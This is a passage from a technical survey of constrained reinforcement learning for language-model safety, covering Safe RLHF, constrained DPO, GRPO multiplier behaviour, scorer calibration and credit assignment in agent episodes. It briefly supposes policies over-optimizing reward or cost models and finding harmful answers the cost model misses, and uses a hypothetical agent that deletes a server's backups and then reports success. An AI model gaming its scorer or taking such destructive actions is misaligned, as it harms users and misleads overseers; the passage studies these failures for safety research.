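Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions but gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They ran the whole pipeline for three rounds, collecting new labels and training new reward and cost models in each. Before the second and third rounds, they also red-teamed the latest model, searching for prompts that made it misbehave. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The multiplier started at 1 in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third, and α rose from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round.

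According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 also compared answers from different models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In human judgments, the final model gained 364 points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgments gave gains of 245 and 268 points.

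These were large gains on both measures for 2023, though from a weak starting point. They also reflect three rounds of fresh labels and red-teaming, so we can't tell from them how much the adjustable multiplier contributed.

To compare Safe RLHF with fixed weights, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

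This is reasonable evidence that the multiplier reduces the need for tuning, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight can do as well, because the grid includes no weights between 2 and 5. A changing weight might still help during training, for example by making the model safe first and then relaxing the penalty.

### Safe RLHF-V and images

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images. They found that training was much less stable than with text alone and that the ordinary multiplier update could make the model collapse. They went back to adding a multiple of the excess to λ itself, and kept λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

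In the Safe RLHF training curves, λ quickly rises to its maximum and stays there while the model becomes safer. It then oscillates together with reward and cost, and finally declines to zero. If λ has settled at zero, the model stays within the cost limit without any penalty. But λ also falls to zero in an ordinary oscillation, during the half when the model is cautious, so telling the two apart would require longer training.

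The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 labeled pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, the reward model reached 86.3% and the cost model 80.4%.

Ji and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five sets of prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. In all 15 cases, the trained model beat its original version on both safety and helpfulness. The paper's main reported improvements, 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, seem to be relative to a 50% win rate. One of the models, LLaVA-1.6-7B, had average win rates of 66.7% and 67.1%, about 17 percentage points above 50%.

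On the researchers' own test set, PPO trained on safety alone gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a safety win rate of 95.7%, compared with 57.9% for Safe RLHF-V. This gap is expected, because a constraint stops rewarding extra safety once the limit is met.

In a separate test on the Qwen2-VL-7B model, results with a fixed multiplier depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adjustable multiplier, both win rates were around 70% regardless of its starting value.

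### Limits on the reward models themselves

A constraint can also guard against a flawed reward. Optimizing a reward model's score too far makes answers worse, because the model only approximates what people want. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the score at which quality starts to fall the *proxy point* and use multipliers to keep each reward near it.

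The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the output matched the original line in wording, and the other measured how closely it matched in intent, such as asking or informing. The researchers used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgment. As training increased either reward, this average rose until the reward reached a value called its proxy point, then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

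The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring both rewards to equal their targets. An equality constraint allows a negative multiplier, which pushes a reward back down when it exceeds its target. A second version, which only required the rewards to be at least as high as their targets, did nearly as well. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers chose those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the targets. A third version maximized the rewards while forbidding them to exceed their targets. It did worse, apparently because the conflict between the objective and the constraints made training unstable.

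Moskovitz and colleagues kept the multipliers within fixed bounds and updated them with little momentum, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high long after a constraint was met. Their method, like PPO-Lagrangian, measures violations from recorded outcomes, because early value predictions were too inaccurate.

The experiment was small, with two rewards and no human raters. Finding the targets also requires some access to the true measure of quality. Later work, such as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), uses the method as a baseline with a learned reward model. Safe RLHF's cost model could also be over-optimized, since a policy trained to lower its cost score may find harmful answers that the cost model fails to detect.

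### Would a fixed penalty work better?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the cost model and the multiplier. They train the cost model as a plain classifier of safe and unsafe answers, and replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$J_R-\lambda\max(0,\;J_C-d)$$

Their theoretical objection is that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but have only K labels, so a safe answer could get a positive cost just because another answer is even safer. This happens in their example with five answers. But the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes both labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

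That loss changes the result of the example. Suppose a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always rank a second safe answer as more harmful. Each pair contributes −log σ(C + 0.9) − log σ(−C), where C is the second answer's cost. This is smallest at C = −0.45, which is on the safe side of zero, regardless of the number of pairs. A real network can't set each score independently, so it can still misjudge safe answers, but the example doesn't show that it will.

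The empirical objection is that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. It scored one refusal as unsafe, apparently because of the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Pandit and colleagues ran the cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, where it flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. That is 58% accuracy, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96%. A different cutoff, checkpoint or version of the data might explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the individual examples are better evidence of a keyword problem than the error rate is.

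In theory, the fixed penalty shares an advantage with P3O, because any coefficient above the correct multiplier gives the right policy. In the two-action example with λ = 2, the objective rises until the policy takes the risk 30% of the time, then falls.

The "certifiable" guarantee is that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least $R_{max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{max}$ bounds the size of the reward. This is narrower than the name suggests, because it covers the average cost and not individual answers, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that training finds the best policy. The proof further assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative expected reward. Without that assumption, λ has to be twice as large, which is 400 for rewards between −10 and 10 and a permitted excess of 0.05.

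The researchers chose a moderate λ by trial and error. A value of 30 made every answer safe but many of them unhelpful, while values that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers unsafe. So the fixed penalty requires some of the tuning that an adjustable multiplier is meant to avoid.

An ablation separates the two changes, with human judges rating the answers:

| cost model | training objective | safe | safe and helpful |
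|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| classifier | multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| classifier | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The classifier helped more than the fixed penalty, and most of the gain appeared only when the two were combined. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a classifier made a poor cost signal, but the training data may explain the difference. Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on 2,500 examples, including many *jailbreaks* (prompts that disguise a harmful request), and drew the test prompts from the same collection. That favors their classifier over a cost model trained on other data.

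In a larger human comparison on 1,172 prompts, their model's win rate against Safe RLHF was 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with ties counted as half. The advantage is credible but fairly small, and the abstract's figure of about 60% for both is too high.

### Training without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that, with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r satisfies

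$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared, and the policy can replace the reward model in the Bradley–Terry loss.

A constrained version has to optimize r − λc, but annotators compare answers on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, never on that combination. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get around this in two steps. They first use ordinary DPO to train a helpful model $\pi_r$. Subtracting the equation for r − λc from the equation for r then gives

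$$c(y)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi(y)}+\text{constant}$$

An answer's cost is thus proportional to the logarithm of the helpful model's probability of giving it divided by the final model's. The second step puts this expression into the loss for harmlessness comparisons and trains π directly. The method trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three and fits on a single large GPU.

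Comparisons still don't define the zero point of the cost, so they can't show whether the policy meets its limit, which is needed to update the multiplier. In their theoretical analysis, Du and colleagues get this information by repeatedly asking people whether the latest model's answers are safe. Their guarantee holds if the preference data cover enough kinds of answers, and it applies to a policy drawn at random from all training rounds. In the experiments, they either fix λ at a value from 1 to 4 or adjust it using a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so the adaptive version still depends on a third trained model.

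The final model of Dai and colleagues beat every version of the new method on the Safe RLHF test data, according to both Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models and GPT-4. The new method scored best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The new method's clearest benefit is therefore lower memory use, with some loss of quality on the safety data.

The evidence for adjusting λ in this method is confusing. Du and colleagues write that 20 adaptive steps greatly improved the model trained with λ = 2. But in their tables, the adaptive version at the recommended limit scores −3.0 on harmlessness and −10.0 on helpfulness, against 10.6 and 0.1 for a fixed λ of 3. Both tables use the same scorers and test set, and higher scores are better. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.6 moved helpfulness from −10.0 to 1.7, so the result is very sensitive to the limit.

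Other preference methods handle the multiplier differently. According to Du and colleagues' summary, SafeDPO drops it and swaps the order of a pair when the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe. SACPO assumes the right multiplier is already known. PeCAN calculates it from the reference model's answers before training the policy, which is possible because the KL penalty gives a formula for the best policy at every λ.

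### Why one answer is an easier case

Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation of their work and suggest extending it to multi-turn ones. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, but in several ways it is closer to a single decision than to a robot's episode. Each token changes only the text, and nothing outside the conversation happens while the model is writing. The cost model can score the complete answer before anyone acts on it, and a filter could still block it.

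The policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so if we treat a whole answer as one action, changing the policy can't lead to unfamiliar states, which were the source of error behind CPO's worst-case bound. The average cost is also simple to estimate, since each answer gets one score and a training run can produce thousands of answers with little compute.

An agent that uses tools has none of these advantages. If it deletes a file on its third turn, a score at the end of the episode comes too late to prevent the deletion, and training has to identify which of perhaps 40 turns caused the harm. The harm may not appear in the text the cost model scores, because a polite final report can follow a damaging command. Each action also changes what the agent sees next, so a new policy leads to situations that neither critic has been trained to evaluate.

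An agent with a 1% chance of taking a harmful action on each turn has about a 33% chance of taking at least one in 40 independent turns. Averaging costs across turns also makes less sense when costs can be negative, because 39 harmless turns can cancel the cost of one that deletes a file, even though the file is still gone.

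## What happens to the multiplier when there is no critic?

Without a critic, λ still rises and falls with measured cost, but it can lose its effect on the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the dominant critic-free algorithm for language models, rescales the scores in each group of answers to a standard spread. If the program subtracts the cost penalty before rescaling, raising λ may have no effect on the policy update.

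### Grading answers against each other

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A language model's critic is typically another model about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It may also be hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token, while the critic has to make accurate predictions at every earlier one.

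GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them and compares each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer i, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in answer i gets the same advantage $A_i$, and the policy is then updated with a clipped step, as in PPO. The original experiments sampled 64 answers per question.

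Suppose a model gives four answers to a harmful request, and a scorer estimates the probability p that each answer is harmful. The reward is 1 − p and the cost is p, so the penalized reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p.

| p | reward at λ = 0 | penalized reward at λ = 4 | GRPO advantage at either λ | advantage without dividing, λ = 0 | advantage without dividing, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
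| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.45 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.45 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −2.5 | −1.34 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

Raising λ from 0 to 4 makes both the standard deviation and every deviation from the mean five times as large. Their ratio stays the same, so the update doesn't change, even if λ rises to 400.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, derived this cancellation and observed it in training. With standard GRPO and a limit on harmful answers, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers to held-out adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% without the limit.

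When reward and cost measure different things, λ affects the update in groups where both vary. But if all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, they differ only in cost, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ. Suppose eight attempts at a task all succeed and one of them incurs a cost of 1. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 100.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. With λ = 4, the update is then five times as strong, as the Lagrangian prescribes (last two columns of the table). This variant, called Dr. GRPO, was developed for a different reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that dividing by each question's own standard deviation weights questions unequally, depending on their difficulty. For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*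 (2026) gives this weight as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where p is now the success rate. An improvement on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

Neither version can learn from a group whose answers all have the same reward and the same cost. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski et al., 2026) points out that if every attempt in a group overspends, a fixed penalty for overspending cancels out, however large λ is. Han avoided such groups by using only prompts for which four sampled answers included both harmful and harmless ones, which left 130 of 598 candidates.

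### Standardizing reward and cost separately

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the division but apply it earlier. Their starting point is the obvious way to add constraints to GRPO, which is to combine the signals and then standardize the total:

$$S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \sum_k \lambda_k C_{k,i}, \qquad A_i^{\text{joint}} = \frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

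Constrained GRPO standardizes the reward and each cost on its own, and only then weights them:

$$A_i^{\text{separate}} = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i}-\bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}$$

The weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_k$ are positive and sum to 1. With a single constraint, this normalization has the same effect as dividing by $1 + \lambda$ in PPO-Lagrangian. Each cost is 1 if the answer breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the designer can state each limit as a violation rate.

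In the example of eight successful attempts, the costly one now gets an advantage of −2.65 times the weight on cost, so a weight of 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect of a weight of 1.

Girgis and colleagues prove that joint standardization couples the multipliers. Every term is divided by $\sigma_S$, which depends on all the multipliers, so raising one also changes how strongly the reward and the other constraints act. Suppose a group has one reward and two costs, all uncorrelated and with the same spread, and all three weights are equal. Each standardized signal then has an effective weight of 0.58. Quadrupling the multiplier on the first cost raises its effective weight to 0.94 and lowers those of the reward and the second cost to 0.24 each.

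Within one group, though, the shared denominator shrinks all the terms by the same factor, so it doesn't distort the trade-off between reward and cost. The harm comes when groups are added up, because the denominators of groups in which cost varies grow as λ rises, which offsets the extra weight λ was supposed to give those groups.

As with standardized advantages in OmniSafe, the multiplier here no longer measures units of reward per unit of cost. With GRPO, the penalty for a violation, in units of reward, also varies between groups, because it is the ratio of the weights multiplied by the group's $\sigma_R/\sigma_C$. If half of the answers succeed and half violate the rule, the penalty equals the ratio of the weights. If half still succeed but only one in eight violates the rule, it is about 1.5 times as high. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve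 the original Lagrangian.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at separate standardization for fixed weights. In their example, two answers are graded on two pass-or-fail tests, and one answer fails both. Joint standardization gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other answer passes one test or both. Separate standardization gives −1.41 and +1.41 when it passes both. They also tried skipping the division when training a small model to call software tools. The model chose the right tools about as well as with standard GRPO but failed to learn the required format, so skipping the division isn't always enough.

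### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two formulas on a 10-by-10 grid, using five random seeds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It incurred one cost for stepping on lava, which covered 20% of the tiles, and another when its battery fell below 10%. The limit on each violation rate was 1%. With joint standardization, both rates collapsed to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose towards their limits as the agent used the risk it was allowed, and learning was steadier.

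In a further test with fixed weights, joint standardization almost eliminated contact with lava even when the lava penalty had a weight of only 0.01. We should expect this if many groups contain only successes or only failures, because dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales even a small penalty up to full size.

The driving test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan the next four seconds of driving in a given scene. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, scores each plan between 0 and 1, and the score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other rules. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car starts from a poor position and has to correct it. Girgis and colleagues set targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction, and used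 progress, comfort and similar measures as the reward.

| method | stage 1 score | stage 2 score | no at-fault collision, stage 1 | in drivable area, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, separate | 0.490 | 0.370 | 90.8% | 66.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, joint | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% |
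| Constrained GRPO, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% |

Separate standardization beat joint standardization in both stages. In the joint run, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance remained below target and progress kept rising. The cause is probably the same as in the gridworld, with the roles reversed. If all the plans in a group stay on the road, they differ only in progress, so even a tiny weight on progress has full effect.

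The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is closer. Its critic was a second model of the same size, with a separate output for the reward and for each constraint. PPO-Lagrangian scored lower in stage 1 and higher in stage 2, but it caused about a third as many collisions in stage 1, so it did better if collisions matter most. Neither method reached 99% on collisions or on the drivable area, and the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

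The PPO baseline's discount factor of 0.99 per token may also have put it at a disadvantage. At that rate, a score at the end of a 300-token answer has only about 5% of its weight at the first token.

In the arithmetic test, models answered school-level word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The reward favored short answers. The constraints required the answer to be correct, in the right format and a whole number. The target for correctness was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the size of the model. The table shows the share of correct answers on the test set:

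| model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, joint | Constrained GRPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

All the models met their targets on the training questions, but none met the correctness target on the test questions. At 3 billion parameters, the PPO-Lagrangian model also wrote the longest answers, averaging 753 tokens compared with 350 for Constrained GRPO, even though training rewarded short answers. Training probably went badly in that run, so the accuracy gap of 16 percentage points is weak evidence about critics in general. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were about equally accurate, and Constrained GRPO averaged 257 tokens compared with 328 for PPO-Lagrangian.

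These tests support separate over joint standardization more strongly than they support GRPO over PPO. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since used separate standardization to train models that control robots.

### When the scorer's average is wrong

Even if λ reaches the policy at full strength, its updates may be based on the wrong number. Han trained a model to answer questions about images, with another language model as the scorer. For each answer to a harmful request, the scorer gave the probability that the answer was harmful. For each answer to a harmless request, it gave the probabilities that the answer was a refusal and that it was useful. Han set a 10% limit on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, each with its own multiplier.

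The policy update compares answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the scorer ranking them correctly. The multiplier update compares the scorer's average score with the limit, so it depends on that average being accurate, and a scorer that ranks answers well can still have a biased average.

Let h be the true rate of harmful answers and b the scorer's bias, so the scorer reports an average of h + b. The multiplier update is

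$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\bigl(\lambda + \eta\,(h + b - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\bigr)$$

If λ settles between zero and its cap, the bracket must be zero, so the true rate h equals d − b. With a limit of 10% and a scorer that underestimates the rate by 4 points, training would settle at a true rate of 14%. If the true rate stays above d − b whatever the policy does, λ rises to its cap, and the cap determines the result. If the true rate is already below d − b, λ falls to zero and the constraint no longer affects training.

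Han's scorer overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the measured rate would have exceeded the 10% limit even if the model had never refused. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3.0 by the end of training, although the true refusal rate on harmless requests was only about 2%. This pushed the model away from refusing in general, which worked against the limit on harm.

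To test the other predictions, Han distorted a second scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, drove both multipliers to their cap of 10. Cubing each probability, which turns 0.1 into 0.001, sent both multipliers to zero, and harm was 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scorer. Each distortion had the same effect on the multipliers in all three seeds.

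The remedy is to calibrate the scorer:

1. Train once without limits and collect the model's answers to the training prompts along the way.
2. Have a stronger model label a few hundred of them as harmful or not, and as refusals or not.
3. Fit a curve that never decreases, called an isotonic map, from the scorer's probabilities to the rates in the labels.
4. Use the mapped probabilities in the penalty and the multiplier update, but keep the original ones in the reward.

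The answers should come from throughout training because the scorer's bias on harm changes with the policy. The reward uses the original probabilities because the map has flat steps, which would give different answers the same score. In a one-seed comparison with the second scorer, also using the map in the reward raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0%.

The main experiments used a policy with 2 billion parameters, a scorer with 4 billion and three seeds, with 80 training steps per run. Han measured harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts and refusals on 100 harmless ones, all held out from training:

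| advantage | limits | harmful answers | refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard GRPO | none | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| separate standardization | uncalibrated | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| separate standardization | calibrated | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| no division | none | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| no division | uncalibrated | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| no division | calibrated | 6.1% | 4.0% |

Harm was lower with calibrated limits than with standard GRPO in every seed. Refusals rose from about 1.3% of harmless requests to 4%, but that is a difference of only a few answers on 100 prompts. On a larger set of 400 harmless requests, the calibrated model refused at most 2%. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, cut harm to 5.0%, about the same level as the calibrated limits, but the model refused 25% of the 100 harmless requests.

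The same model labeled the calibration data and judged the final answers, which could have favored the calibrated runs. Han checked this by fitting a map to another model's labels, which changed harm in the version without division from 6.1% to 6.6%. A human annotator also agreed well with the judge on 200 answers.

More seriously, λ may not have settled. Han labeled all the training answers from one calibrated run, and only 3.2% of those from the last 20 steps were harmful. This is far below the 10% limit, so λ should still have been falling. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model being more cautious than the limit requires, and the harm rate could rise back towards the limit in a longer run.

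### A limit on length

Answer length is a simpler cost because a program can count it exactly. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models to solve mathematical problems while keeping the average answer within B tokens. The cost taken directly from the Lagrangian is (L − B)/B for an answer of L tokens, so answers shorter than B tokens have a negative cost. They found that this cost could make training collapse. In one run, answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before recovering.

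Their solution is to use a different cost in the policy update:

$$c = \max\Bigl(\frac{L-B}{B},\;0\Bigr)$$

An answer within the limit now has no cost, so the policy gains nothing by making it shorter. The multiplier update still uses the average of the original cost, so λ falls when the average length is below B.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the constant pressure to shorten every answer whenever λ is positive. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably makes this pressure much worse, because their method applies it to the combined reward. Suppose the limit is 1,500 tokens and a model gives four wrong answers of 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens. All four earn zero reward, so with the original cost their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive λ, however small. With the new cost, all four advantages are zero. The experiments don't test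 standardizing the reward and cost separately, which might also have prevented the collapse.

With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 50.3% on four mathematics benchmarks and used 2,462 tokens per answer. The original model scored 51.1% with 5,176 tokens, and standard GRPO scored 48.4% with 3,484. The average answer length on the benchmarks exceeded 2,000 tokens because the limit applied to the training problems, where the program also cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens.

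With a stricter limit of 1,000 tokens, the adjustable multiplier reached 47.1% accuracy with 1,643 tokens. A fixed λ of 0.05 gave answers of similar length but only 41.5% accuracy, and a fixed λ of 0.001 gave similar accuracy but used 3,396 tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried only three fixed values, so a value between them may work better.

They also prove that changing the cost can lower the best attainable accuracy by at most B divided by the maximum length. For a limit B of 2,000 and a maximum length of 4,000, that bound is 50 percentage points, so only the experiments can show whether the actual loss is small.

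### What does a cost critic add?

GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole answer, so every token gets the same advantage regardless of which part caused the cost. If one sentence in a 300-token answer gives harmful instructions, training penalizes the answer's polite opening as much as the harmful sentence. Over many groups these errors tend to average out, because the same opening also appears in harmless answers, but that takes more samples. A cost critic would predict low cost before the harmful sentence and high cost after it, so most of the penalty would fall on the tokens in that sentence.

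The loss grows with the number of steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, estimates that with 100 turns and a single pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO and found that PPO's critic was worth its added computation when computation was scarce, but that GRPO reached the same performance more efficiently when computation was plentiful. The batch size GRPO needed to match PPO grew with the length and complexity of the task.

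Those results concern critics for reward. Serious harms are usually much rarer than successes, so an algorithm has fewer chances to average out errors in which actions it blames. This strengthens the case for a critic, but the critic also has fewer examples of harm to learn from, and λ multiplies its errors.

*DeepSeekMath* describes an intermediate option in which a scorer grades each step of an answer. A token's advantage is the sum of the standardized grades of the steps that end at or after it, so it no longer includes costs from earlier steps. This requires a scorer that can recognize harm in an unfinished answer. The advantage still depends on the costs that followed in that one answer, whereas a critic estimates the average cost over all the ways the answer could continue.

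PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using discounted costs but updates the multiplier using undiscounted costs. GRPO removes this mismatch because it drops the critic and scores each answer by its total cost, without discounting.

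## How well do these methods carry over to long language-model agent episodes?

Constrained training works reasonably well for language-model agents when the cost is frequent and a program can count it, as with steps or tokens. There is much less evidence on rare, serious harm, and several parts of the method become harder to use.

An agent's episode alternates between text that the model writes and observations that its tools return. The state is the whole history, which grows with every turn and almost never repeats, so a critic must almost always make estimates from histories that weren't in its training data. A turn may contain hundreds of tokens, so the designer has to choose whether to treat each token or each turn as an action. Harm can appear many turns after the decision that caused it. Episodes also vary in length, from perhaps three turns for one request to a hundred for another.

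The history can also omit information the cost critic needs. If nothing the agent has read shows that a folder holds a company's only backups, a critic reading the same text can't predict that deleting the folder will be harmful.

### Which turn caused the harm?

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent takes ten turns of about 200 tokens each. In turns 1 to 3, it lists folders and reads a configuration file. In turn 4, it writes a script to delete old files, but the file pattern also matches the backups. In turns 5 to 8, it works on other parts of the request. In turn 9, it runs the script and deletes the backups, which incurs a cost of 1. In turn 10, it reports success.

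Episode-level credit, as in GRPO, gives every token in an episode the same advantage. If one attempt in a group of eight causes harm with a cost of 1 and the other seven have a cost of 0, the average cost is 0.125, and each token in the harmful attempt gets a cost advantage of 0.875 before any division by the standard deviation.

Turn-level credit uses a cost critic that makes a prediction at the start of each turn. Suppose an accurate critic predicts 0.1 before the script exists, 0.8 once the agent has written it and 0 after the deletion. The residuals are then 0.7 for turn 4, 0.2 for turn 9 and 0 for the rest. The table shows the resulting advantages, computed using GAE with κ = 0.95 and no discounting. The last column is for a critic that hasn't learned to recognize dangerous scripts and predicts 0.1 until the deletion.

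| turn | episode-level | turn-level, accurate critic | turn-level, critic that misses the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: reads files | 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| 4: writes the script | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 5–8: other work | 0.88 | 0.16 to 0.19 | 0.73 to 0.86 |
| 9: runs the script | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 10: reports success | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate critic removes most of the blame from turns 5 to 8. Turns 1 to 3 still get a lot, because κ = 0.95 passes later residuals back at nearly full size. This averages out over many episodes, since the same file listings also come before safe scripts. Lowering κ to 0.5 reduces the blame for turn 1 to 0.09. But if the critic misses the link, κ = 0.5 also leaves only 0.03 for turn 4, where the mistake happened.

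Running the script gets only 0.20 because this agent nearly always runs the scripts it writes, so doing so is barely worse than its average. If it checked most scripts first, running one unchecked would get more of the blame.

Token-level credit applies κ at every token. With an accurate critic, it precisely locates the mistake: the tokens that set the wrong file pattern get 0.7, while a token 20 places earlier gets 0.25. If the critic misses the link between the file pattern and the deletion, the cost first appears about 1,000 tokens later, and its weight at the mistake is 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The mistake gets almost no blame, whereas the turn-level method still gave it 0.70. Setting κ to 1 removes this decay, but every token up to the deletion then gets the same 0.9.

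Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found support for working with turns. They studied 2,048 episodes of a search agent, averaging about eight turns each. In the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions. Their method runs GAE over turns and then adjusts the result for individual tokens:

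$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{turn}} + \beta\,(a_{\text{token}} - \bar a)$$

Here $a_{\text{token}}$ is an estimate based only on the current turn, $\bar a$ is its average over that turn, and β sets how strong the adjustment is. The adjusted values still average $A_{\text{turn}}$ over the turn, so long-range credit shrinks once per turn, while the wrong file pattern can still get more blame than the rest of the script.

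Ren and colleagues report gains over other methods on search, tool-use and automation tasks, with models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Their critic predicts only reward. The same formula would work for cost, but if harm is rare in the training data, a cost critic's predictions may not jump as clearly between turns.

### Should the limit apply per episode or per turn?

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm on each turn, about 1% of its 10-turn episodes and 9.5% of its 100-turn episodes will include harm. A limit of 1% per episode therefore allows the short tasks and rules out the long ones, although the risk per turn is the same. The policy can easily comply by ending long tasks early.

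A limit per turn has the opposite weakness, because an agent can lower its rate of harm by adding pointless turns. An agent that causes harm once in 20 turns has a rate of 5%, and 20 extra harmless turns would halve it.

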